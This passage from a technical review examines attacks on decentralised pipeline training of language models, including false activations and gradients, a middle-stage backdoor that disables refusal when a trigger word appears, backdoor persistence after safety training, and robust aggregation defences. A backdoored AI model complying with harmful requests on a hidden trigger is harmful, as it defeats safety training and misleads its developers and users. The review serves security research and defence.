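| OPT, abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2, wikitext | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2, abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At a rate of 70 per cent, all twelve attacks made the model worse, and eleven made it useless. The mildest, the forward attack on OPT with wikitext, raised the perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the most harmful by a factor of 87. In the 2024 conference version, Lu and colleagues write that the increase exceeds 200 times at this rate, but their figures, which are the same in both versions, do not support this.

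For OPT on abstracts, flipped activations and random gradients led to almost exactly the same perplexity, 1,384, and their results were nearly the same on web pages too. The two attacks have little in common, so this is unlikely to be chance. Both models may have stopped using the context and instead predicted each token according to how common it is. Any model that did this would get about the same perplexity on a given text, regardless of which attack damaged it.

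When 30 per cent of training steps were attacked, the attacked model had a lower perplexity than the one trained without any attack in seven of the twelve cases. GPT-2's perplexity on wikitext was 40.1 without an attack and 25.5 with random gradients. Lu and colleagues suggest that the honest steps outweighed the false ones, and that the clean models had overfitted, having trained for so long that they had begun to memorise the training text and were getting worse on other text. An occasional false message would interfere with memorising. In the earlier preprint, they add that they had turned off dropout, a common protection against overfitting that randomly sets some numbers to zero during training. They did this so that the extra copies of layers in their proposed defence would match the originals.

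This explanation is plausible and fits the defended runs, which skipped some layers after an attack and also beat the clean models. It still needs testing, for example by comparing the attacked models with clean ones whose training stopped earlier. If it is right, the clean models are a poor baseline, and the table understates the harm in every column. Despite the odd results, attacks in 30 per cent of steps can be harmful. At that rate, the forward attack on GPT-2 with web pages raised the perplexity from 53 to 989.

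The experiment cannot show whether false activations do more damage than false gradients, because the two attacks differ in method as well as direction. One changes only the signs of the true numbers, and the other discards them. If the attacker was equally likely to hold any of the four middle stages, a false gradient directly reached an average of two and a half of the six stages, while a false activation reached all six. Yet the backward attack at 70 per cent did at least as much damage to OPT as the forward attack.

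### The same false messages in both directions

Dolatabadi and colleagues sent the same kinds of false message forwards and backwards, which makes the two directions easier to compare. They trained a model of 0.6 billion weights, built like Meta's Llama 3, with 16 stages of one layer each and eight replicas per stage. The 128 participants were simulated on a few data-centre servers. The first stage and the last two were honest. Each of the other 13 stages had two malicious replicas, making 26 malicious participants in all. They began to attack in groups of six after the honest warm-up.

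The table shows the final loss without any defence, on web text that was not used for training.

| False message | Sent as an activation | Sent as an activation gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| All ones | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Random numbers with standard deviation 1 | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| Random numbers scaled to the true message | 7.68 | 4.18 |
| The message from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
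| True message plus noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| True message with every sign flipped | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| True message with 1% of signs flipped at random | 4.67 | 3.98 |

The asymmetry is clearest with the zeros. In a model like Llama 3, each layer adds its result to the vector it received and passes on the sum, so an activation contains the results of all the earlier layers. Replacing it with zeros erases them. The later layers have no constant terms, so they output zeros too, and the model gives every possible token the same probability. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the loss is ln 128,000, or 11.76. This matches the table, and Dolatabadi and colleagues found the same loss to three decimal places on the two other text datasets they tried.

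When a gradient is zeroed, the earlier stages learn nothing from that piece of text. Their weights do not move in a wrong direction, and they still learn from any honest gradients their other replicas receive. The loss rose only from 3.82 to 3.94.

The exact match with 11.76 also suggests that the attackers were still sending zeros while the researchers measured the loss. If so, the figure includes the effect of those zeros, and some of the damage would disappear if honest participants ran the same weights. This complicates the comparison, because measuring the loss requires only a forward pass. A false activation can affect the measurement directly, while a false gradient can affect it only by having already changed the weights. The losses of around 10 in the right-hand column must therefore come from lasting damage to the weights.

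The loss was about 7.7 when the attackers sent ones, random numbers or old messages in place of the true activations. None of these contains information about the current text, so the honest layers that receive them can at best learn how common each token is. This would explain why such different attacks had almost the same result. In a separate test, the attackers sent an out-of-date average of recent activations, pushed steadily in one direction with some noise added, which was meant to look normal to a verifier. The loss without a defence was similar, at 7.78.

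Flipping every sign did much less harm, with a loss of 4.11. A flipped activation still contains all the information, and the honest layers had thousands of steps to adapt to it. Lu and colleagues saw far more damage from the same attack, possibly because their models had less chance to adapt. They started from models that already relied on the original signs and used a learning rate more than a hundred times smaller.

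### When false gradients are worse

False activations reach more stages than false gradients, but in the table, ones, added noise and old messages are clearly more harmful as gradients than as activations. Random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 are also more harmful as gradients, by a smaller margin.

The difference in size between activations and gradients explains most of this. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, and argue that activation attacks can therefore do more damage, because the attacker has larger numbers to work with. But a message of fixed magnitude should do more damage as a gradient. A vector of ones may be roughly the size of an honest activation, but it is enormous compared with an honest gradient, and the earlier stages compute their weight gradients from it. The random gradient attacks support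 this reading. Random gradients with a standard deviation of 1 led to a loss of 9.60, while those scaled to the true gradient led to a loss of only 4.18.

Size does not explain the result for old gradients, though. The loss was 10.16 with gradients from 100 steps earlier, which should be about as large as current ones. Perhaps old gradients keep correcting errors that the model has already corrected, so it overshoots. They could push the same way for a hundred steps before changing direction, whereas random gradients of the same size would partly cancel out over many steps.

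The main contrasts also held on the other two collections of text. Small differences are less reliable because Dolatabadi and colleagues mostly ran each setting once, and two runs without any attack on one collection ended 0.02 apart. The rise of 0.12 from zeroed gradients is well above that and was similar on all three collections. The runs were short, so the results describe attacks near the beginning of pre-training. In 5,000 steps, each with 96 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model saw about half a billion tokens, fewer than one for each of its weights.

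### How much of the training the attackers touched

Each sequence has to pass through every stage, so attackers who make up only a quarter of each stage can affect almost every pipeline. With two attackers among the eight replicas in each of thirteen stages, the chance that a given pipeline contains no attacker is 0.75¹³, or about 2 per cent. Once all the attackers are active, probably none of the eight pipelines is clean, and the averages within each stage contain very few honest gradients, although three quarters of the participants are honest. Even the first group of six attackers would affect four or five pipelines if they were scattered at random.

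Random routing does not prevent this, because a microbatch still needs a participant from every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran the attacks under SWARM on 128 rented cloud machines. Three of the eight replicas in each attacked stage were attackers, and about 15 per cent of them were active at a time. Without a defence, the attacks disrupted training there too.

These experiments do not measure what one attacker does among many honest replicas. If (2,3) is the only dishonest participant in the four-by-eight example, seven of the eight pipelines are clean. Dolatabadi and colleagues address this case only in theory. They argue that if one of d replicas in stage s adds a small error δ to its activation, the stage's average weight gradient changes by at most

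(G_s/d) ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the error and G_s is an amplification factor. To get G_s, they multiply the largest effect that the stage's weights can have on its output by the largest factor by which each later stage can stretch an error.

The division by d is sound, since it follows from taking a plain average. The amplification factor looks too small because it counts the later stages only once, while an error travels forwards through them to the loss and its effect then travels back. The scalar example doesn't show this because the weight of stage 3 is 1. If that weight is 3, an error of δ in the output of stage 2 changes the prediction by 3δ and the activation gradient that returns to stage 2 by 9δ. The input of stage 2 is 1, so its weight gradient also changes by 9δ, but the formula gives a maximum of 3δ.

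The formula also assumes a small error, but most of the attacks in the table are not small. The original scalar example is a better guide to large errors. Suppose eight copies of that pipeline process the same input, and stage 2 flips the sign of its activation in one of them. Stage 1's average gradient is then (7 × 2 − 6)/8 = 1, and stage 3's is (7 × 2 + 6)/8 = 2.5. Stage 1 learns at half the honest rate but in the right direction, whereas the same message reversed its direction in a single pipeline. This holds only if the message keeps its normal size, because a plain average divides a larger message's effect by eight but does not limit it.

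## How one stage can plant a hidden behaviour

The holder of a single stage can try to plant a backdoor instead of disrupting the training. In April 2026, Ersoy and colleagues reported what they believe is the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. They divided a language model with one billion weights into four stages of four layers each and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker, who held the second stage, wanted the finished model to answer harmful requests, such as requests for help making malware, if the prompt contained a chosen trigger word, and to behave normally otherwise.

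The attacker has to link a word to a kind of answer without seeing the prompt or the reply, so it prepares that link before the training run starts.

### A change prepared in advance

The starting model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which anyone can download. The attacker can therefore run all four stages on its own machine, where it sees both the text and the answers. It trains this private copy to have the backdoor, but lets only the second stage change. The other stages keep their public weights, so whatever the second stage learns has to work together with them. The attacker then subtracts the public weights of stage 2 from the new ones:

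Δ = θ₂ (prepared) − θ₂ (public)

During the shared fine-tuning, the attacker adds Δ to the weights of its own stage, all at once or in portions. This preserves most of what the stage has learned about finance in the meantime, whereas overwriting the stage with the prepared weights would erase it.

The method depends on the other stages staying close to their public versions, because the attacker fitted Δ to those. This is a reasonable assumption in fine-tuning, which usually changes weights only slightly, but not in pre-training, where the attacker has no finished model to fit Δ to in advance.

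### Why a few middle layers are enough

Suppose an activation consisted of just two numbers. The first, r, is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The second, t, is 1 if the trigger is in the prompt and 0 if not. The later stages refuse whenever r is 1. An honest second stage passes r on unchanged, while an altered one passes on r(1 − t). The later stages then receive the usual r unless the trigger is present, in which case they receive 0 and treat the request as harmless. No other stage has to change, because the first already passes on information about the words and the later ones respond to r as before.

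Real activations have thousands of numbers, and no single number stands for harm, but there is good evidence that a middle stage receives what it needs to recognise a trigger. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts lead to different activations in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They also give a method for reconstructing the exact text from the activations. The holder of a middle stage doesn't see the text directly, but the activations still contain it. A backdoor only has to detect one word or phrase, which requires much less than a full reconstruction.

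In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied how a trigger works inside models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The models' developers had planted a harmless backdoor in pre-training that makes the model switch from English to French or German when it reads a sequence of three Latin words. Lasnier and colleagues gave each model a fake trigger, replaced the activations at one layer with those that the real trigger produces, and measured how much more probable French or German text became. They found that information about the trigger forms in the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of the layers. In a model with four equal stages, those layers are in the first stage, just before the attacker's layers. The comparison with Ersoy and colleagues' experiment is imperfect, because these models had learned the trigger in all their layers. In that experiment,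 the honest first stage had never learned the trigger, so the attacker's own stage had to recognise it.

The same study suggests why later layers need no changes. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to the language switch. Of the ten most important heads for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most important for producing French or German ordinarily. The trigger mostly activated mechanisms the model already had. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also work this way.

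Ersoy and colleagues' attacker wants to switch off refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in a model's activations, meaning one fixed combination of their numbers, controlled refusal. Removing that direction made chat models comply with harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for different kinds of refusal, and components of refusal that remained after one direction was removed. The 2024 experiment also removed the direction at every layer, but a middle stage can remove it only in its own layers, and later layers might compute it again.

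Experiments on weights offer a more direct comparison with a pipeline stage. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied blocks of four layers from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted how many refusals came back. They copied only the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately and mattered far more than the attention weights. They tested two pairs of models on three sets of harmful prompts, and in all six searches, copying the ninth to twelfth layers restored the most refusals. These layers are between 25 and 43 per cent of the way through the models, which falls within the second of four equal pipeline stages.

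On its own, though, that block restored only 13 refusals on 100 harmful prompts in one pair, compared with 61 for the feed-forward weights of all layers. In the other pair, it never restored more than 2 out of 30. Refusal therefore does not reside in one block. But an attacker wants to stop the model refusing, which may be easier than making it refuse. If refusal needs several blocks to work together, damaging one could be enough to stop it, though Zong and colleagues did not test this.

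*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) also identified a range of layers that are important for safety, and proposed leaving them unchanged during fine-tuning. In a decentralised run, this rule could prevent an accidental loss of safety, but the participant who holds those layers can ignore it. A coordinator could instead hold them on its own machines, which might help, although nobody has shown that this would stop an attacker in another stage.

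### Earlier attacks through the weights

Researchers had planted backdoors by altering weights several years earlier, but they assumed an attacker with access to the whole model. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered an attacker who publishes a tampered model for others to download. The backdoor still worked after users had fine-tuned the model on their own data to classify sentiment or to detect spam or toxic comments.

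Such backdoors could wear off if the user trained with a high learning rate. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, noticed that fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers, so they planted the backdoor in the lower ones as well. After fine-tuning on short film reviews, their trigger made the model misclassify 56.5 per cent of the targeted reviews, compared with 18 per cent for a version of Kurita and colleagues' method and 8.9 per cent for a clean model. But when they prepared the backdoor on those reviews and the user fine-tuned on a different collection, the figure was only 15 per cent. The second of four stages is in the lower half of the model, which may help a backdoor there to last, but Ersoy and colleagues did not compare it with a later stage.

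In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing some of the weights directly, without poisoned training. They used neurons with little influence on the normal result to make the model give a wrong label when a picture contained a small pattern. The backdoors worked at least 96 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. Hong and colleagues expect that no defence based on examining a finished model will be complete, because an attacker who knows the test can adapt the weights to pass it.

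Ersoy and colleagues' attacker has less power than any of these. It can alter only a quarter of the layers, while honest participants continue to train the rest.

### The finance experiment

After the fine-tuning, Ersoy and colleagues tested the model on harmful requests that they had set aside. It answered safely 80 per cent of the time without the trigger and 6 per cent of the time with it. The loss on finance conversations was almost the same as in a run without an attack, so a coordinator who watched only the loss would have had no reason to investigate.

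Ersoy and colleagues describe this as a 94 per cent success rate, but that figure includes unsafe answers the attack did not cause. After fine-tuning without any attack, the model gave unsafe answers to 20 per cent of the harmful requests. This is a known side effect of fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the text is harmless. The trigger therefore accounts for about 74 of the 94 percentage points, which is still a very large effect.

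Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. It makes mistakes, and might, for instance, mark a refusal as unsafe because it repeats part of the request. Ersoy and colleagues do not mention checking its verdicts by hand, as Zong and colleagues did with theirs. An "unsafe" verdict also doesn't establish that the instructions would work, and the model that wrote them is small enough that it may well get them wrong. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. But Llama Guard 3 assessed answers with and without the trigger, and equally frequent mistakes in both groups would not create a gap of 74 points.

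### What later training removes

The backdoor can survive the safety training that developers often do after fine-tuning. Ersoy and colleagues trained their finished model on safe answers to harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the model still gave unsafe answers to more than 60 per cent of harmful requests.

This was the result when the attacker added Δ gradually. When the attacker added all of Δ at the start of fine-tuning, the same safety training erased the backdoor. According to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post from Gensyn, where the two lead authors work, the single addition also produced a huge spike in the validation loss. That spike made the attack easier to notice than the gradual one.

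Ersoy and colleagues do not explain why the backdoor was harder to remove when it was added gradually, and their experiment does not distinguish between two possible reasons. The sudden change may have raised the loss so much that the next steps of fine-tuning partly reversed it, leaving a weaker backdoor for the safety training to erase. Or the fine-tuning may have had less time to weaken the gradual change, because much of it arrived later.

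The 60 per cent figure also depends on how thorough the safety training was. It used a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so each step would have changed the weights much less. Other researchers have found that later training can remove far more of a hidden behaviour.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The backdoor initially worked on more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. Preference training on clean data, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then brought the success rate close to zero in all four models. The researchers read the answers themselves rather than relying on a judge.

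However, the backdoor had not necessarily gone. Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the data for a form of preference training based on reinforcement learning. This poison and the poison in the fine-tuning data each achieved almost nothing alone. Together they restored the backdoor in the larger models, so the fine-tuning must have left some trace that the clean training had only suppressed. In another test, after a round of clean preference training of a different type between the two poisoned stages, the later poison could not restore the backdoor. A low backdoor success rate after safety training is therefore weak evidence that the weights are clean, particularly if strangers will take part in further training.

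Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied larger models that write and run code. The attacker supplies the entire model, and an unsuspecting developer then trains it on harmless programming tasks, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The backdoor makes the model send a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appears in the code. It worked every time before the developer's training, and the table shows how often it worked afterwards, in 100 tests per entry. The attacker had optimised the strengthened backdoors to survive the developer's training.

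| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion weights | strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion weights | strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion weights | strengthened | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor without any knowledge of the trigger, but reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. Neither stage was safety training, and nothing in the harmless tasks would have penalised the behaviour. The attack on the largest model would also have raised suspicion in anyone who knew the original's score on a standard programming test. The original solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7 per cent even before the developer's training.

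Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, likewise found that backdoors tend to fade during further fine-tuning unless the attacker designs them to last. When the attacker does, more than 99 per cent of the effect can persist. By these standards, 60 per cent is high for a backdoor that the attacker had not designed to last. Either adding it during fine-tuning makes it unusually durable, or the safety training was too mild to be a good test. Applying Sanderson and colleagues' preference training to Ersoy and colleagues' model would help show which explanation is right.

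### How far the result reaches

Ersoy and colleagues tested the attack on only one dataset, although they say in their abstract that it works "independent of the learned domain or dataset". They used one model, which is tiny by current standards, and tested one position in the pipeline. They don't mention repeating any runs. They tried several ways of adding Δ and present the one that worked best. An attacker in a real run would have to choose without seeing the result, although it could rehearse on its own copy of the model.

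The attacker's share of the model also matters. Four layers out of sixteen is a large share, and each participant in a longer pipeline would hold a smaller one. The smallest share that would be enough is unknown. Larger models might be easier or harder to attack this way, since Zhan and colleagues' results show no simple trend with size, and their attacker controlled every layer rather than just one stage.

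The attacker had other advantages in the experiment. It knew the starting model and its own place in the pipeline, and it held the only copy of its stage. Nobody compared its messages with normal ones or repeated its calculations. The study therefore shows that an unprotected pipeline is vulnerable, but not whether a defence would have stopped the attack. Gensyn nevertheless concludes in its blog post that verification based on learning what normal training looks like may provide no security. The unchanged loss gives some reason for concern, but a verifier can examine much more than the loss.

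Gensyn's business is decentralised training, so it has a commercial interest in which defences people trust. That makes independent confirmation more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the experiment, which exposes a weakness in the kind of system the company works on. No replication, test on a larger pipeline or dedicated defence seems to have appeared between April and October 2026.

Ersoy and colleagues also say that the attack would work in reinforcement learning, but they did not test this. Two of them had already studied a different attack in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025). In that setting, each participant holds a full model, writes answers to problems and shares them so that everyone can train on all the answers. The training method gives each answer a single score, mainly for its format and final result, and applies that score to every word. A dishonest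 participant can therefore add something unwanted to a correct answer, and the other models learn it along with the rest.

With one dishonest participant out of four, honest models began to insert a meaningless phrase into almost all their answers after about 40 rounds. In another test, more than half of the programs they wrote included a software library chosen by the attacker. These behaviours appear without a trigger, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense, and they are easier to find. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences, using an honest copy of the model to check how probable a submitted answer is and asking another language model to judge the answer. The defences stopped every attack except one that taught the models to write needlessly long answers, which are hard to tell from honest long ones without a limit on length.

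## What one participant can do to a shared average

Ersoy and colleagues' attacker held the only copy of its stage. If a stage has several replicas, or if every participant holds the full model, the participants average their updates. Unless something limits the size of each update, one participant out of eight can control the whole average, even though its update has only an eighth of the weight.

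### Why a plain average gives no protection

Suppose seven honest participants each send an update of 1 for a weight, and the eighth sends −15. The average is (7 − 15)/8 = −1, so the optimiser moves the weight in the opposite direction to the honest updates.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one participant can do this to any linear average. Write V₁, …, Vₙ for the updates and λ₁, …, λₙ for the share each one has in the result, with no share equal to zero. The combined update is

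F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ

If participant n wants the result to be some vector U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ

Multiplying this vector by λₙ and adding it to the other weighted updates cancels the honest updates and leaves F = U. In the example, every share is 1/8 and U = −1, so V₈ = 8 × (−1) − 7 = −15. Giving a suspect a smaller share does not help, because the suspect can send a proportionally larger vector. Only a share of zero would work, and the others can't assign it without knowing who is dishonest.

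The participant has to know the honest updates to make the average exactly U, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. A participant that only wants to ruin the model doesn't need to know them, since a large enough vector outweighs the sum of the honest updates. A participant can also falsify the portion of the average that it computes for the others in all-reduce, even if its own gradient looks normal.

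One remedy is to clip every update, shortening any that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 1, the −15 becomes −1 and the average is 0.75. The limit has to apply before the averaging, because the usual cap on the averaged gradient would leave the unclipped average of −1 unchanged. Clipping also needs an honest majority, since k dishonest participants out of eight can pull the average down to (8 − 2k)/8, which is zero when k is 4.

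Real gradients have billions of numbers, and honest participants' gradients differ because they are computed from different text. Their typical length also changes during training, so a fixed limit on it is hard to choose. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that compare the participants' gradients with one another.

### Krum, the median and centred clipping

In a slightly more realistic example, the seven honest updates are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. Their average is still 1, and the dishonest update of −15 still lowers the average of all eight to −1.

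Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, uses one participant's update and discards the others. The coordinator first chooses f, the number of dishonest participants to allow for. For each update, it measures the squared distance to every other update and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest, where n is the number of participants. Krum selects the update with the lowest total. With f = 2, each total covers the four nearest updates. Krum selects 1.0, whose total is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10. The total for −15 is about 999.

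The total of squared distances leaves out distant updates because including them would let two dishonest participants exploit it together. One could send an extreme vector that drags the overall average far away, and the other could send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the participants' values for each number in the gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses it together with the trimmed mean, which drops a set share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With eight values, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth in order, here 0.95. As long as fewer than half of the values are false, the median lies within the range of the honest ones.

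Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a reference vector v, normally the combined update from the previous step. For each new update xᵢ, the coordinator takes the difference from v and shortens it if it is longer than a limit τ. It then adds the average of these differences to v:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

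No single participant can move the result by more than τ/n. If v is 1 and τ is 0.5, the differences for the honest updates add up to zero and the −15 contributes −0.5. The result is 1 − 0.5/8, or about 0.94. The coordinator can repeat the calculation from the new v, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one round was often enough.

| Rule | Result in the example | Dishonest updates it allows for | Among 8 replicas | Among 32 full copies |
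|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | f, where 2f + 2 < n | 2 | 14 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | fewer than half | 3 | 15 |
| Centred clipping | 0.94 | one tenth, according to the proof | 0 | 3 |

The limits for Krum and centred clipping come from proofs, and either rule may still work beyond them. Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem for centred clipping doesn't cover even one dishonest replica out of eight, but they did not try to find the best constants. In their experiments, centred clipping coped with 5 dishonest participants out of 25, and with 11 under one attack.

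### Honest updates have to resemble one another

All three rules treat an update that is far from the others as suspicious. That makes sense only if the honest updates are close together, so the proofs assume that honest participants draw their data from the same source. Blanchard and colleagues' proof also requires the noise in the gradients to be small. For Krum with eight replicas and f = 2, the true gradient must be more than 6.3 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest participant's estimate. Larger batches reduce the noise, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. However, the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, and the guarantee eventually stops applying, so the proof shows only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

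Rules that choose a middle value can fail even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on 16 machines, each computing its gradient from one image at a time. Half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Krum and the median-based rules reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. The gradients for the rarer digits were always in the minority, so the model never learned those digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

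Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language data is similarly uneven. In the four-by-eight example, if only two of the eight replicas in a stage meet a rare word at a given step, a median could discard the correction they both compute. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a limit on how lopsided the gradients are. Without that assumption, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a stage with 1.9 billion weights, that factor is about 43,000. The actual error may be smaller, but the guarantee is of little use for a large model if the assumption fails.

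Small, consistent deviations can stay within the normal variation of honest updates and still add up over many steps. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule that treats each step in isolation can fully prevent this. They instead have each participant send a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum. Averaging cancels most of the noise in honest updates, which makes a steady push in one direction easier to detect. In their image classification tests, this improved nearly every rule, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

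### Averaging without a trusted server

The rules above rely on a trusted server that receives every update. A run over the internet may not have one, and a single server would struggle to receive full gradients from hundreds of participants. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no server, for participants who each hold a full copy of the model and can all read the training text.

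At each step, a public random number determines which text each participant must use to compute its gradient, so anyone can repeat the calculation later. Each participant splits its gradient into n parts and publishes a hash of each part, a short fingerprint that would change if the numbers changed. It then sends one part to each of the others. Each participant uses centred clipping to combine the parts it has received, then sends the result to the others.

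A participant could return a false result for its part of the average. To catch this, Gorbunov and colleagues use the fact that once repeated clipping has settled on a final v, the shortened differences between the gradients and v add up to zero, because otherwise v would still be moving. Checking this directly would mean sending all the gradients to everyone. Instead, the participants wait until everyone has published a hash of its results, and then jointly draw a random direction. For every part, each participant publishes a single number measuring how far its own shortened difference points in that direction. If the numbers for any part do not add up to zero, a participant has lied.

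The participants also choose a few validators at random after each step. A validator repeats another participant's gradient calculation and compares the hashes. If it reports a mismatch, everyone else repeats the calculation and bans either the cheat or the false accuser. This check requires different machines to produce exactly the same numbers.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 16 participants, 7 of whom were dishonest. The attacks began after 1,000 steps, and the honest participants had usually banned all seven within another 150 steps. With two validators per step, which takes up an eighth of the computing power, accuracy recovered after all six kinds of attack. Most of the other defences they tried failed against most attacks, even with a trusted server. The coordinate-wise median did not train the model properly even without attackers.

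They also pre-trained a small language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines with 7 attackers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but recovery took much less time than training from scratch would have. The test left out two of the subtler attacks that require attackers to know the honest average, because those attacks were hard to run efficiently on separate machines, so it is weaker evidence than the image experiment.

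Random checks work well against a participant who cheats all the time. With one validator among 16 participants, 9 of them honest, an attacker has roughly a 4 per cent chance of being checked by an honest validator at any given step. An attacker who cheats at every step is unlikely to last 150 steps, but one who cheats only once would probably go undetected, so clipping has to limit the damage from that step.

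The method does not transfer directly to pipelines. A validator with a full copy of the model needs only the weights and the text to recompute a gradient. To check (2,3), it would also need the activations and activation gradients that (2,3) received, and those came from other machines that may have been dishonest. A later defence, Dolatabadi and colleagues' SENTINEL, can be combined with robust aggregation, so that SENTINEL covers the messages between stages and robust aggregation covers the weight gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) revisits the theory of MultiKrum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates and so wastes less work.

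### Eight replicas are a small group

In the four-by-eight example, each stage needs its own honest majority. Krum tolerates 14 dishonest participants among 32 full copies, but only 2 among the 8 replicas of one stage. Three attackers in the same stage exceed that limit, although they are fewer than a tenth of all participants.

Assigning participants to stages at random makes it less likely that more than two attackers share a stage. But with five attackers among the 32 participants, the chance that no stage has more than two is only about 66 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for three attackers. These figures assume that an owner cannot improve its odds by joining under several names.

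An honest replica can also send a false weight gradient if it computed the gradient from a false activation. With fixed routes, the false activations from (2,3) affect only one of the eight gradients in each of the other stages, and a robust rule may reject that one as an outlier. With random routes, about an eighth of the text that each replica processes has passed through (2,3), so all eight gradients contain a similar share of the error and comparing them reveals little.

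### When one replica's edit spreads

A participant can also alter its own copy of the weights, as Ersoy and colleagues' attacker did. The effect depends on whether the replicas average gradients or weights. The rest of this subsection is inferred from the arithmetic rather than measured.

Suppose (2,3) adds a change Δ to its copy of layers 9 to 16. If the replicas average gradients at every step, Δ stays in that copy, where AdamW's weight decay very slowly shrinks it. Δ can influence the other copies only through the gradient from (2,3), which makes up one eighth of the average. A backdoor that hardly affects ordinary text probably hardly affects the gradients on ordinary text either, so little of it would spread this way.

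If the replicas average their weights instead, every copy receives Δ/8. Whether an eighth of a backdoor does anything is unclear, because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. But the participant can restore the full edit in its own copy before each average. Ignoring any correction from honest training, the share of the edit in all copies after r rounds is

1 − (7/8)^r

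This is 12.5 per cent after one round, 49 per cent after five and 88 per cent after sixteen. A participant that exaggerates its weights could get there in a single round, by the same arithmetic as the −15, unless the others clip or reject its message. DiLoCo has the same weakness.

The final checkpoint is a separate risk. The coordinator has to assemble the finished model from some copy of each stage.

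| How the coordinator gets stage 2 | Share of Δ in the checkpoint after one edit |
|---|---|
| Gradient averaging; takes an honest replica's copy | none directly |
| Gradient averaging; takes the copy from (2,3) | all |
| Gradient averaging; averages the eight copies at the end | one eighth |
| Weight averaging; takes any honest copy after the average | one eighth |

If the coordinator picks a replica at random for the checkpoint, it has a one in eight chance of taking the altered copy. Under gradient averaging, all eight copies should be the same, so the coordinator can largely avoid this by comparing their hashes to find the one that differs, provided that the machines round their calculations identically. Under weight averaging, even honest copies diverge between rounds, so the coordinator would have to compare them straight after an average. A participant could also show an honest copy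 of the weights while computing with another, but the checkpoint would at least be clean.

### Backdoored adapters passed between peers

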